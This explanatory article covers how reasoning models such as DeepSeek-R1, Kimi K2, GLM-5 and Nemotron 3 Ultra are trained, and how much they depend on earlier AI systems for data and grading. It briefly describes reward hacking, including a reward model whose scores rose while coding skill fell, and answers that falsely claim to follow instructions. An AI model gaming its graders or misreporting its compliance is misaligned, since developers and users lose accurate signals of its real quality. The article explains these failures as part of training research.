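# Whether Training Reasoning Models Depends on Earlier AI Systems, and What That Means for Measuring Capability by Research Speed

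## How a reasoning model is trained, and the question about earlier AI systems

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, often several thousand words of them, before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made the approach widely known. Each is a program with a very large number of adjustable weights. Given some text, the program assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, and it writes by choosing one token after another.

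Developers train a reasoning model in three stages. Pretraining teaches the model to continue ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. During the last two stages, developers often use existing AI systems to write problems or example answers, or to score attempts. It is an open question whether developers could manage without that help, and the answer matters for the popular practice of measuring an AI system's capability by research speed.

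### Two tasks, before any scoring

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reproduces in full a maths example and a writing example from R1's training data. Following these two tasks through each stage shows where training needs something the model cannot supply itself.

The maths problem is of the competition kind. Take some positive numbers a₁, a₂, … aₙ that add up to 17, and let Sₙ be the smallest possible value of

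√(1² + a₁²) + √(3² + a₂²) + … + √((2n − 1)² + aₙ²).

The math problem asks for the only n for which Sₙ is a whole number, which is 12. The writing task asks for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along".

Pretraining prepares the model for both tasks, though nobody sets it either one. The training program shows the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights a little. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, which itself supplies the correct next tokens. By the end, the weights reflect a great deal of algebra and light verse, but the model has no settled habit of answering. It continues a page the way such a page might continue, so it may well follow the maths problem with another one.

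SFT uses the same kind of adjustment, but on examples that each pair a task with a complete response. A person or a machine has to write that response. In DeepSeek's maths example, the response opens with a long stretch of thinking that treats the sum as the length of a staircase path running 17 across and 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n² up. It then uses calculus to find that the shortest such path has length √(n⁴ + 17²). If this length is a whole number m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) must equal 289. The only factors that work are 1 and 289, which gives m = 145, n² = 144 and n = 12. The thinking ends by substituting 12 back in to check, and a clean solution follows. Maths examples in this data set average about 6,100 tokens each, so writing them by hand would mean several pages per problem.

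The poem's example has a thinking section too. It settles on the sea as a theme, picks a rhyme scheme, plans where the twist should fall, and ends in two four-line verses. Because a poem has no answer key, whoever writes the example also decides what a good poem looks like. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, a survey of more than 150 studies and system reports, note that a model trained on another's worked solutions can pick up its formatting, its way of expressing doubt and its sense of when to stop. DeepSeek describes shaping R1's style through its examples. R1-Zero, a sister model that went straight from pretraining to RL, tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns. The company gave R1 a conversational "I" because users found it more engaging, and it warns that this may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

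### Reinforcement learning and the source of the score

RL takes the worked solution away. The model gets the problem, writes its own attempts and receives a number for each. In DeepSeek's procedure the model writes sixteen answers to every question, and the training program works out how each did against the others:

advantage = (score − mean score of the sixteen) ÷ standard deviation of the sixteen.

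Suppose four of the sixteen answers to the staircase problem reach 12 and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program then makes the token choices in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. To limit large jumps, it caps the size of each change and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

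The formula also shows why the choice of problems matters. If all sixteen answers are wrong, or all are right, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Li and colleagues point out that a problem's difficulty depends on the model, so the same problem can be too hard for one, useful for training a second and too easy for a third. Someone therefore has to keep finding harder problems as the model improves.

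The model's answer must then be scored. For the maths problem, this can be done by a programmatic verifier, which is ordinary code that checks an answer. DeepSeek has the model put its final answer in a marked box, and a few lines of code compare the contents with 12. For programming tasks, the code runs the model's program against a set of tests. For formal mathematics, a proof checker goes through the proof line by line. These checks take very little compute, which matters because R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or more than five million answers to score. However, a bad argument that happens to reach 12 gets the same score as a good one, and Li and colleagues point out that rule-based checkers sometimes reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

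Developers call the task, its setting and the way of scoring the result an RL environment. For the staircase problem, the environment is little more than a question and the number 12. For a model learning to fix software, it may be an entire code repository where the model can open files, make changes and run tests, and the score depends on the state of the repository when the model finishes. In both cases, a person or a program other than the model wrote the problem and the method of scoring it.

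The poem is harder to grade. Code can confirm that it ends in the required words, and perhaps count the lines, but it cannot measure how good the poem is. The older method was to have people compare pairs of answers. The alternative is an AI grader, a model that scores another model's output, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training (the stages after pretraining), Nathan Lambert gives the example of a rubric for a request for five obscure artifacts to put in a museum exhibition. Some of the criteria are hard rules, such as "exactly five distinct artifacts". Others are principles, such as using language that stimulates curiosity. A rubric for the tentacles poem would have one hard rule, about the ending, and the rest would be principles.

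An AI system can grade answers directly during RL, or its judgments can be used to train a separate model that does the grading. DeepSeek asked its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers to everyday requests. V3 judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It used 66,000 such pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that reads an answer and returns a single number, and this network scored answers during RL. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of writing tasks from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, used an AI grader directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, wrote a rubric for each creative-writing prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 then compared the answer from the model being trained with a strong reference answer and awarded 1 if it was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it was worse.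 The grader also scored the model's thinking. Each time the model found a fault in its own draft, it gained a point if the fault was real, the proposed fix fitted the rubric and the final text included the fix. Otherwise it lost a point.

Graders of this kind are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds answers that the grader scores highly but people do not like. DeepSeek saw its reward model's scores rise while the trained model got worse at programming contests. It therefore did not use AI-based scores for maths and code problems that a rule could mark, and used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of RL. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 avoided training a reward model by using only RL prompts that code can mark unambiguously (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026), which excludes tasks such as writing poems.

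### Whose output the model learns from

The stages can repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, describes R1's recipe as SFT, RL, SFT and RL again, with each stage used to collect data for the next. In the second round of SFT, the example answers may come from a model that the same team trained a few weeks earlier. People tend to call all of this "training on AI-generated data", but the phrase covers three different things.

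One is the model's own practice answers. The sixteen attempts at the staircase problem are AI-written text that the model learns from, but they come from the model being trained and don't show which attempt was right. The verifier adds that information. Some developers extend this with self-play, in which a model (or two copies of it) sets problems as well as solving them. Li and colleagues argue that self-play still needs outside material, but that the need moves to whatever decides which attempts count, which can be a known answer, a program that executes the code, or a majority vote among many attempts.

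Another is help from an earlier version of the same model. After R1's first round of RL, DeepSeek had that version answer a large set of problems several times each, kept the correct and readable answers, and used about 600,000 of them as SFT examples for a fresh copy of the pretrained model. The printed solution to the staircase problem is one of these examples. A developer who has never had access to anyone else's AI could still do this, but it would have to train the earlier version first and pay for the computing.

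The remaining case is help from a different model. DeepSeek-V2.5, an older model, wrote programs that generate test cases for competition coding problems, and the team filtered the test cases using known correct and incorrect solutions. V3 polished and translated R1-Zero's solutions for R1's first round of SFT, after human annotators had rewritten some to show the style they wanted. V3 also wrote the thinking sections for some tasks outside maths and code, apparently including the poem. V3 and R1 are not entirely separate, though, because both were trained from the same pretrained model. Claude's rubrics in the Alibaba study are a clearer example, because one company's finished product helped train another's.

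Lambert defines synthetic data as any training data that another AI model generated at least in part, so practice answers don't count, while the other two cases mostly do. Distillation, a related term, means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In its older technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token. Now it often just means SFT on text that the stronger model wrote. Lambert points out that a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, and that one alternative is self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with a hint added to its input. The coding company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 this way. When a judge spotted a common bug in the model's work, it inserted a hint at that point, and the model then learned to produce the same output without the hint. This method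 still relied on a judge and a list of common bugs that were separate from the model.

The rest of the argument concerns earlier AI systems, meaning finished models that developers use as tools to train other models. V3 counts when it is used as a judge, and so does Claude when it is used to write rubrics. The sixteen practice answers do not count, because ruling them out would rule out RL itself. An unfinished version of the model from earlier in the same training run is a borderline case, and how to treat it depends on what one wants to know.

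### The two questions

Could a developer train an equally strong model with the same budget, staff and computing power, but without earlier AI systems? Strength and resources both have to be fixed, because with unlimited money and time people could in principle write every solution and grade every poem themselves, and with a low enough standard almost any recipe would work. The answer may differ for different parts of the work, since the staircase problem can be graded with just an answer key, while grading the poem requires reading and judging it.

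The claim that an AI makes research twice as fast compares a company that has the AI with one that does the same work without it and takes twice as long. If the second company could not train a reasoning model at all without the AI, there would be no second time to compare. A commenter raised this problem under *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, a forum post in which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed rating AI systems by how much they speed up the work of an AI company's staff. The problem matters to safety policy because companies attach commitments to related measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that on reaching this threshold, the company must pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap.

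## What developers report about AI-made data and AI grading

Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and publish long technical reports on how they trained them. Three of these reports are detailed enough to show which AI system did which job. *Kimi K2* (2025) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, *GLM-5* (2026) covers one from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers the largest model from the American chip maker NVIDIA. GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra are reasoning models. The July 2025 version of K2 answers without thinking at length first, but Moonshot trained it in the same three stages. Like the two newer models, K2 was also trained to act as an agent, which works through a task over many steps using tools such as a search engine or a code editor, and Moonshot made much of its data for that purpose.

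### How AI feedback came in

For the first chatbots, people did nearly all the work after pretraining. RL based on their comparisons of answers is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model made some of the comparisons by judging answers against a written list of principles. Lambert describes it as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. Researchers debated whether AI comparisons were good enough, but these became the default, partly because they were cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs from $1 to more than $10, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent.

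Lambert also holds that synthetic data worked in post-training only once there were models about as strong as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. He says Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable to write or supervise training data, and that models became able to judge other models' answers between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If he is right, the developers of the first GPT-4-class model must have had little AI help in post-training.

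Lambert's threshold isn't sharp, though. Constitutional AI came before GPT-4, and so did the OpenAI model that wrote the answers in Alpaca, a Stanford data set from early 2023 that he lists among the early landmarks. The threshold reflects what practitioners found usable, and it probably holds better for hard reasoning tasks than for simple chat.

The data sets on Lambert's list grew quickly. Alpaca had about 52,000 prompts and 10 million tokens. Tülu 3, from 2024, had about a million prompts and 500 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning data set from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. It had only slightly more prompts than Tülu 3, but the average length rose from roughly 500 tokens per prompt to more than 8,000 because it includes the reasoning. People could write thousands of short chat answers, but few would write out 8,000 tokens of reasoning even once.

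### Filtering, rewriting and writing the pretraining text

Developers now use AI systems even in pretraining, though how much varies widely between developers. Pretraining would seem to need the least AI help, because the text already contains the correct answers.

Zhipu used them mostly to sort. GLM-5's pretraining took in 28.5 trillion tokens. For maths and science, language models scored candidate documents, and the pipeline kept the most educational ones. For ordinary web pages, a classifier that had learned partly from AI-written labels picked out pages with rare knowledge. In the maths and science data, Zhipu's filters strictly excluded any text that looked synthetic, AI-generated or template-based. (It did add synthetic agent sessions in a later phase, when it was teaching the model to handle long inputs.)

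*Kimi K2* reports that Moonshot used a language model to rewrite training text because good human text is running short and a model learns less from each repetition when the same passage is repeated many times in training. The language model rewrote passages in different styles and from different perspectives, working through long documents in chunks, and an automatic check compared the meaning of each rewrite with the original. It turned maths documents into something like study notes.

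Moonshot tested training on rewritten text with an early version of K2, using encyclopedia text and a quiz of short factual questions called SimpleQA. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.76% correct answers. Ten passes over a single rewrite gave 27.39%, and one pass over each of ten different rewrites gave 28.94%. This is a gain over repeating the original, but the test did not compare the rewrites with ten times as much fresh human text, which a developer would want if it existed. In the main training run, Moonshot limited itself to at most two rewrites of each body of text, and it lists invented facts and unintended toxicity among the problems it has yet to solve.

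NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens in two phases and published the data mixture for each. Synthetic web text made up 32.7% of the first phase and 26.2% of the second. Synthetic questions with answers, in the style of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, made up another 14.7% and 17.1%. Together these come to about 46% of the pretraining data, or roughly nine trillion tokens. The true share may be higher, because the maths category may also contain AI-written text.

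Some of this text came from another company's models. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, wrote 5.4 million summaries of court cases for Nemotron, turned encyclopedia statements into quiz questions, and sorted paragraphs of judicial opinions by their function. NVIDIA tested three of the new data sets by continuing to train a smaller or unfinished Nemotron model for 100 billion tokens, with and without them:

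- The legal data raised the average score on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7.
- The encyclopedia questions raised a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA from 40.24 to 50.16.
- A set of general questions raised GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9, while the maths average hardly changed (87.6 to 87.9).

NVIDIA generated the general questions from the training portions of many public benchmark data sets and kept the test portions out. The model may still have learned the form of exam questions along with the science.

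### Who writes the example answers

AI systems also write most of the responses for SFT. The main difference between developers is whose AI does the writing.

Moonshot mostly used its own models. K1.5, its previous model, and several in-house specialist models wrote candidate answers for K2, and AI or human judges removed the bad ones. Teaching K2 to use tools took a more elaborate setup, because connecting to systems with real users is expensive and raises privacy problems. *Kimi K2* reports that the team collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had AI systems invent over 20,000 more, in fields from smart homes to financial trading. The team then created thousands of agents with different instructions and tools, and had AI write tasks for them, with a rubric for each task.

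Moonshot then simulated sessions in which an agent used tools. One model played the user, with an invented personality and way of talking. A simulator played the tools, tracked what each action changed, and occasionally returned errors for the agent to handle. An AI judge graded each full session against the rubric, and only sessions that passed went into the training set, which came to tens of thousands of examples. K2's training data could therefore include sessions in which AI had invented the tool, the user and the user's problem. Moonshot accepted this for general tool use, but for software engineering, where it wanted authenticity, it ran real code in real test environments.

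NVIDIA relied heavily on outside models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b wrote the examples that taught Nemotron 3 Ultra to think at medium length. To create web-search questions, NVIDIA reused a method from an earlier Nemotron model. A program starts from a well-connected entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and follows four to eight links at random, such as the link from a river to a city on its banks. The chain becomes a question that takes several searches to answer. MiniMax 2.1, a Chinese open-weight model, answered the questions, and its search sessions became the training examples.

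NVIDIA also used part of OpenResearcher, a public collection of more than 97,000 research sessions produced by gpt-oss-120b. It trained on about 21,700 of them (22%) and excluded the rest only because their sources lacked clear permission for commercial use. For safety training, a translation model translated 45,000 English examples into six other languages. The pipeline then translated each one back into English and dropped those that differed too much from the original, which removed 10 to 15% per language. In total, NVIDIA added 10 million new SFT samples for this model, according to a summary on its developer site.

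All of these outside teachers are open-weight models, and a practical reason is access to their reasoning. *CoT-Proxy* (2026), a study of training agents on a stronger model's sessions, notes that companies selling access to closed models return at most a summary of the model's reasoning and encrypt the rest to prevent distillation. Lambert likewise reports that distillation has moved towards open models because anyone with the weights can read the full reasoning. However, *CoT-Proxy* also found that a student that already reasons can learn a teacher's way of handling long tasks from the teacher's actions alone.

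### Where the practice tasks come from

For RL, Zhipu took its maths and science problems from open data sets and from collections it built with annotation companies, so people helped create many of them. It then used AI models to filter the problems. According to *GLM-5*, the team kept those that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models could, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both closed models from competitors.

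The filter's lower limit removes problems that are too easy, and its upper limit helps remove problems with wrong answers in the key. A correct solution won't match a wrong key, so a filter that only looks for problems the model fails will also collect these faulty ones. Suppose 5% of the problems have wrong keys, and one in ten of the rest is hard enough to pass. Out of 1,000 problems, 95 valid ones and 50 faulty ones get through, so more than a third of the "hard" problems have wrong keys. If a stronger model arrives at the answer in the key, the problem is probably valid. A developer whose own model is already the strongest can't make this check. It has to rely on human experts, many attempts by its own model, or problems whose answers can be checked with code.

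Moonshot used K2 itself, rather than an outside model, to select problems of moderate difficulty. It had K2 try each problem several times right after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and used the success rate to decide which problems to keep. For Moonshot's search agent, *Kimi Researcher*, a similar check removed trivial questions, and other filters removed ambiguous and incorrect ones.

Search questions can come entirely from AI. Zhipu started with the more than two million pages that an early search agent had visited, and had a language model extract people, places and facts from them into a large graph. The pipeline picked relatively obscure entries, gathered their neighbours several links away, and prompted a model to turn each cluster into one hard question. The questions then went through three filters. First, a reasoning model with no tools tried each question eight times, and the pipeline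 removed any question the model got right even once. Second, the pipeline removed questions that a basic search agent could answer in a few steps. Third, a checking agent compared the official answer with the other candidates that had turned up, and removed questions with more than one right answer, conflicting evidence or a wrong official answer.

The eight-try rule is strict. If the model has a chance p of answering correctly on each try, the question survives with probability (1 − p)⁸. At p = 0.1 that is 43%, at p = 0.3 about 6%, and at p = 0.5 less than half a percent. So the rule leaves mostly questions that nobody could answer from memory, along with broken questions, which the third filter has to catch. For the hardest searches, which take 50 to 100 queries, NVIDIA turned to data vendors.

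*Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pipeline for another model's search training, with more checking done before any agent attempts the question. Automatic checks test whether the question is clear, whether a searcher could reach the sources, whether the wording gives away the answer, and whether the question is too similar to an existing one. Teacher agents then solve the accepted questions using search, page reading and Python. Faulty questions go back for rewriting, and a serious reasoning error leads to a new attempt or rejection.

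AI can also chain tools together into long tasks. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a project on agents for many kinds of application, maps which tools depend on which others. For example, an agent must look up a booking number before it can cancel the booking. A program searches this map for long chains, and the pipeline built 43,851 standard tasks and 2,004 especially hard ones around them.

Software tasks combine human work with AI-made parts. Zhipu collected bug reports and feature requests from real projects, each with the code change that resolved it, so people had already written the problem, the solution and often the tests. Zhipu still had to get thousands of old projects to run again, which is tedious work. An automated pipeline determined how to install each project and generated the test commands, and a language model wrote the code that reads the test results. The pipeline then sorted the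 tests into those that fail before the fix and pass after it, and those that pass both times. The model in training has to make the first group pass without breaking the second. Zhipu built more than 10,000 of these environments across nine programming languages. Moonshot also built environments from GitHub projects, and for competition programming it supplemented synthetic problems with unit tests that people had written.

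### One environment from draft to training

Tasks in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, show the whole process when AI does almost all the work. Zhipu describes most fully how such tasks are built, and two smaller studies provide the solvability test and the survival rate.

The process starts with a set of seed tasks from real software work. A language model drafts many variations on them. For example, one draft task might be to find and fix the fault in a script that should delete only old log files but also deletes today's. A construction agent turns the draft into working files. These include a written description, a container (a sealed copy of a small computer system, which starts in the same state every time) holding the faulty script, and a test that runs the repaired script on sample files and checks which ones remain.

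A second agent checks the result against criteria that people wrote. The container must build reliably, the tests must match the description, and there must be no easy way to cheat. In the log example, a test that only checks whether today's file survives would give full marks to a script that deletes nothing. Zhipu reports that more than 90% of the containers build correctly, but this figure does not measure whether the tasks make sense.

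The next test is whether a task can be solved. *ClawLoop* (2026), a system in which agents improve by training on AI-written tasks, first checks that the files are complete and well formed. It then runs each task's verifier on a gold solution, a reference answer that should pass, and discards the task if the verifier rejects that answer. For the log script, this would mean applying the reference repair and confirming that the test accepts it.

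When one model writes the task, the solution and the test, it can make the same mistake in all three, and the check won't catch it. Zhipu's other method for terminal tasks has this risk, since a coding agent builds a task from a web page, runs a validation script on its own work and revises until it passes. The real bug reports avoid the problem because a programmer with no connection to the training wrote the fix.

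*Envs-FORGE* (2026), a study of ways to generate environments for agents, ran four generation methods until each had 100 environments that passed verification. The methods had to build between 194 and 210 tasks to get there, so 48 to 52% passed, even though the pipeline tried to repair faulty ones. Each environment that passed took about 23,000 to 29,000 tokens of AI input and output, about the length of four or five of the worked maths solutions in R1's training data. The methods prompted the AI for ideas differently but built and checked tasks in the same way, so their similar pass rates suggest that most of the losses happen in building and checking. These rates leave out drafts that never became files and don't account for any later filtering by difficulty, so the share of raw ideas that end up teaching a model something must be smaller.

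Surviving tasks go into RL, where the model attempts each one several times, as with the staircase problem. At Zhipu, more than a thousand attempts could run at once. Some attempts fail because the container crashes, and counting these would penalize the model for failures it didn't cause, so the system records why each attempt failed and excludes the crashes. If more than half of the attempts at a task remain, the system reuses some of them to fill the gaps. Otherwise it discards them all.

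### Grading the attempts

For GLM-5's maths, science and code training, the team assigned each type of problem a judge model or another evaluation system, which marked answers right or wrong. For chat, writing and translation, *GLM-5* reports combining rules, a reward model that outputs a single number, and a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its evaluation. The generative model is less prone to reward hacking, but its scores vary more when it grades the same answer again.

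Zhipu brought people back in at this point, adding answers by human experts as examples of style, because a model that learns only from other models' judgments drifts towards wordy, formulaic writing.

NVIDIA also uses generative reward models, first to improve the chat performance of the smaller *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and later to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. The grader for Ultra has 550 billion parameters, as many as Ultra itself.

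Moonshot had K2 grade its own answers. In *Kimi K2*, the model writes several answers to a request, then acts as a critic, comparing them two at a time against several rubrics. One set of rubrics expresses the company's general values, another is meant to block known forms of reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff wrote a third for particular kinds of request. Moonshot trained the critic during SFT on existing collections of human or AI preferences. During RL, Moonshot kept updating the critic on tasks that code can check, so that its judgments would stay tied to verifiable results.

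By the definition used here, self-grading involves no earlier AI system. But Moonshot mixed open preference data with its own, and some open datasets of that period, such as UltraFeedback, consist of AI judgments. If Moonshot used one of those, an outside model influenced how the critic grades.

Other graders in K2's training had narrow jobs. One flagged factual claims that the material given to K2 didn't support, and another flagged answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. For safety, one model tried to trick K2 into giving harmful answers, and a judge model decided whether it had succeeded. Li and colleagues warn that with graders like these, the judge becomes part of the data. If the developer keeps the judge's prompt and rubric secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the model has improved or has learned that judge's preferences.

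The most detailed scoring of all happens token by token. In on-policy distillation the student model writes an answer, and a teacher model then computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. The training program uses the difference as the advantage:

advantage = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the advantage is about +0.69, and the token becomes more likely. If the student gave it 0.4 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the advantage is about −2.08, and the token becomes less likely. This method corrects the student at every token, whereas a right-or-wrong score grades only the whole answer.

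The method needs both models to cut text into the same tokens, so, as Lambert points out, it works best within a single company's family of models. Zhipu uses it at the end of GLM-5's training, with earlier versions of the model as teachers, to restore skills that later stages had weakened. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and an NVIDIA training guide lists their fields, including science, software engineering, search and office work. DeepSeek built its V4 models in much the same way, training specialists separately and then merging their skills into one model. Like the earlier version of R1, these teachers are the companies' own models.

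The table sets out who did what in the three best-documented cases.

| Job | *Kimi K2* | *GLM-5* | NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | A language model rewrote knowledge and maths texts, at most twice each | Language models scored documents; filters kept synthetic text out of maths and science | About 46% synthetic; Qwen3 wrote legal summaries and quiz questions |
| Example answers | K1.5 and in-house specialists | GLM-4.7 set the difficulty bar for maths and science | gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax 2.1 |
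| Tasks and environments | Over 20,000 invented tools, with simulated users | Over 10,000 software environments and thousands of terminal tasks; GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro among the models confirming that hard problems were solvable | 1 million new RL tasks and 15 new environments |
| Grading | K2 itself, with rubrics; narrower judge models | Judge models and two kinds of reward model; own earlier versions as teachers | A 550-billion-parameter reward model; more than ten own specialist teachers |

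### What the reports leave out

Developers choose what to publish, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer no comparable account of which model wrote which data for their strongest systems. The record for open-weight models also has gaps. *Kimi K3* (2026), on the much larger successor to K2, highlights RL across general, agentic and coding tasks, but NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the model lists the size of the training text as undisclosed. NVIDIA's entry for DeepSeek-V4-Pro also lists DeepSeek's data collection and labelling methods as undisclosed. NVIDIA is unusually open about its own model and has released weights, data and recipes, but its *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe* warns that it does not fully replicate the RL stage.

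It is hard to identify the causes of a model's performance from what developers publish. Developers now describe their RL algorithms fairly openly, but Li and colleagues point out that the same algorithm can be used with different problems, different writers of worked reasoning and different verifiers. K2 did well on tests of tool use, but outsiders can't tell how much of that came from each of the 20,000 invented tools, the real tools and the 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining.

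Heavy use of AI-made data and AI grading also doesn't show that a developer needed them. Cost alone would explain most of it. *CoT-Proxy* notes that when a stronger teacher exists, learning from its sessions is cheaper than reinforcement learning. A company would take the cheaper route whether or not the other was open. Lambert goes further and says that leading models now need synthetic data to reach the frontier. That may be true of a company whose rivals all use it, since falling six months behind would count as failure. It leaves open whether the same company could get there without synthetic data, given more time or staff.

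The reports include four experiments, but none compared AI-made text with an equal amount of new human-written text. Moonshot compared training on AI rewrites with training again on the original text, and NVIDIA's three tests compared training with and without added AI-made data.

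## Experiments that remove or replace the AI help

A better way to test what developers need is to remove or replace one kind of AI help and measure how much performance drops. In the best-known experiment of this kind, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any example answers. Most of the other experiments use models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, much smaller than frontier models, and measure progress mainly by maths tests.

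### R1-Zero, and what R1 added

DeepSeek built R1-Zero on V3-Base, the pretrained model behind its chat model V3. V3-Base has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. The team skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and instead gave the model a short standing instruction to think before answering.

Half of the score in RL was for accuracy, based on answer matching and program tests. The other half was for format, which code checked by looking for the thinking and the answer between the required markers, and neither half scored the reasoning itself. The training set had about 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check.

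According to *DeepSeek-R1*, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school contest with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH test set, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Nobody had fine-tuned the model on examples of a solver checking its own work, but it had seen a lot of maths and code in pretraining. According to DeepSeek, pretraining let the model produce plausible attempts, from which RL could pick out the good ones. The RL run took about 101,000 GPU hours, which would cost $202,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour, excluding pretraining.

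V3 is a useful comparison because DeepSeek trained it from the same base model in the conventional way, with SFT and then RL. The table also includes R1 after its first round of SFT and at the end of training.

| Test (score out of 100) | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 after first SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school maths contest) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths olympiad) | 43.2 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
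| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (software engineering) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 6.7 | 53.3 |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (everyday requests) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero scored much higher than V3 in maths and science but much lower on tests of following user instructions. Its score on IFEval, which measures instruction following, was below even V3-Base's 58.6, so the training had damaged an ability the base model already had. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

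R1's training began with SFT on a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions in a more readable style. Instruction-following improved a lot, but the AIME score dropped by 19 points, which the team puts down to the small number of examples. Another round of RL brought it back to 74.0. In this round the team also addressed language mixing, one of R1-Zero's most visible faults, by adding a third reward equal to the share of words in the thinking that were in the right language. This word count was enough to keep the language consistent in a test on a 7-billion-weight model, whereas without it the mixing got steadily worse. Coding scores dropped slightly with the reward.

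The rest of the repair used more AI help. After SFT on 800,000 examples, the last RL round included the reward model that DeepSeek had trained on V3's judgments. That round raised AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6 but AIME only from 78.1 to 79.8. R1 finished barely above R1-Zero on AIME and below it on the Chinese olympiad and GPQA. It did much better than R1-Zero on everyday requests and software engineering. DeepSeek credits much of the software engineering gain to the engineering examples in the second round of SFT.

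One problem with the chat scores is that an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, picks the winners on AlpacaEval and on ArenaHard, a similar test where R1 scored 92.3 and R1-Zero scored 53.6. DeepSeek had also collected V3's judgments using ArenaHard's prompt format, so R1's training resembled the test. But R1 did well with human judges too. A week after its release, it tied for first with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in one of the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two unnamed models.

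### How much depends on the starting model

DeepSeek's first attempts at RL without examples, using models with 7 and 16 billion weights, failed. The models fell into repetition as their answers got longer and made no real progress on AIME. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights improved, and the company advises others to start from a large model.

DeepSeek later got the method to work on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small maths model from Alibaba, so size is not the whole explanation. After about 10,000 training steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The team chose it because it came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so its pretraining text could not have contained the output of reasoning models. This makes it one of the cleaner tests of whether the method works without such output, though its score is far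 below R1-Zero's. It probably succeeded where the earlier 7-billion-weight model failed because its pretraining included more maths.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tested RL with rule-based rewards on ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The researchers were concerned that most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero had used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, whose base models can already follow instructions and reflect on their own answers before any RL. Different base models behaved differently during training, but self-checking also emerged in small models from outside the Qwen family.

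If the starting model matters this much, a developer can try to improve it before RL begins. *OctoThinker* (2025) describes improving Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, through mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected text. The first phase steadily builds mathematical ability. In the second, the weight adjustments shrink and the model trains more briefly on chosen data to shape its behavior.

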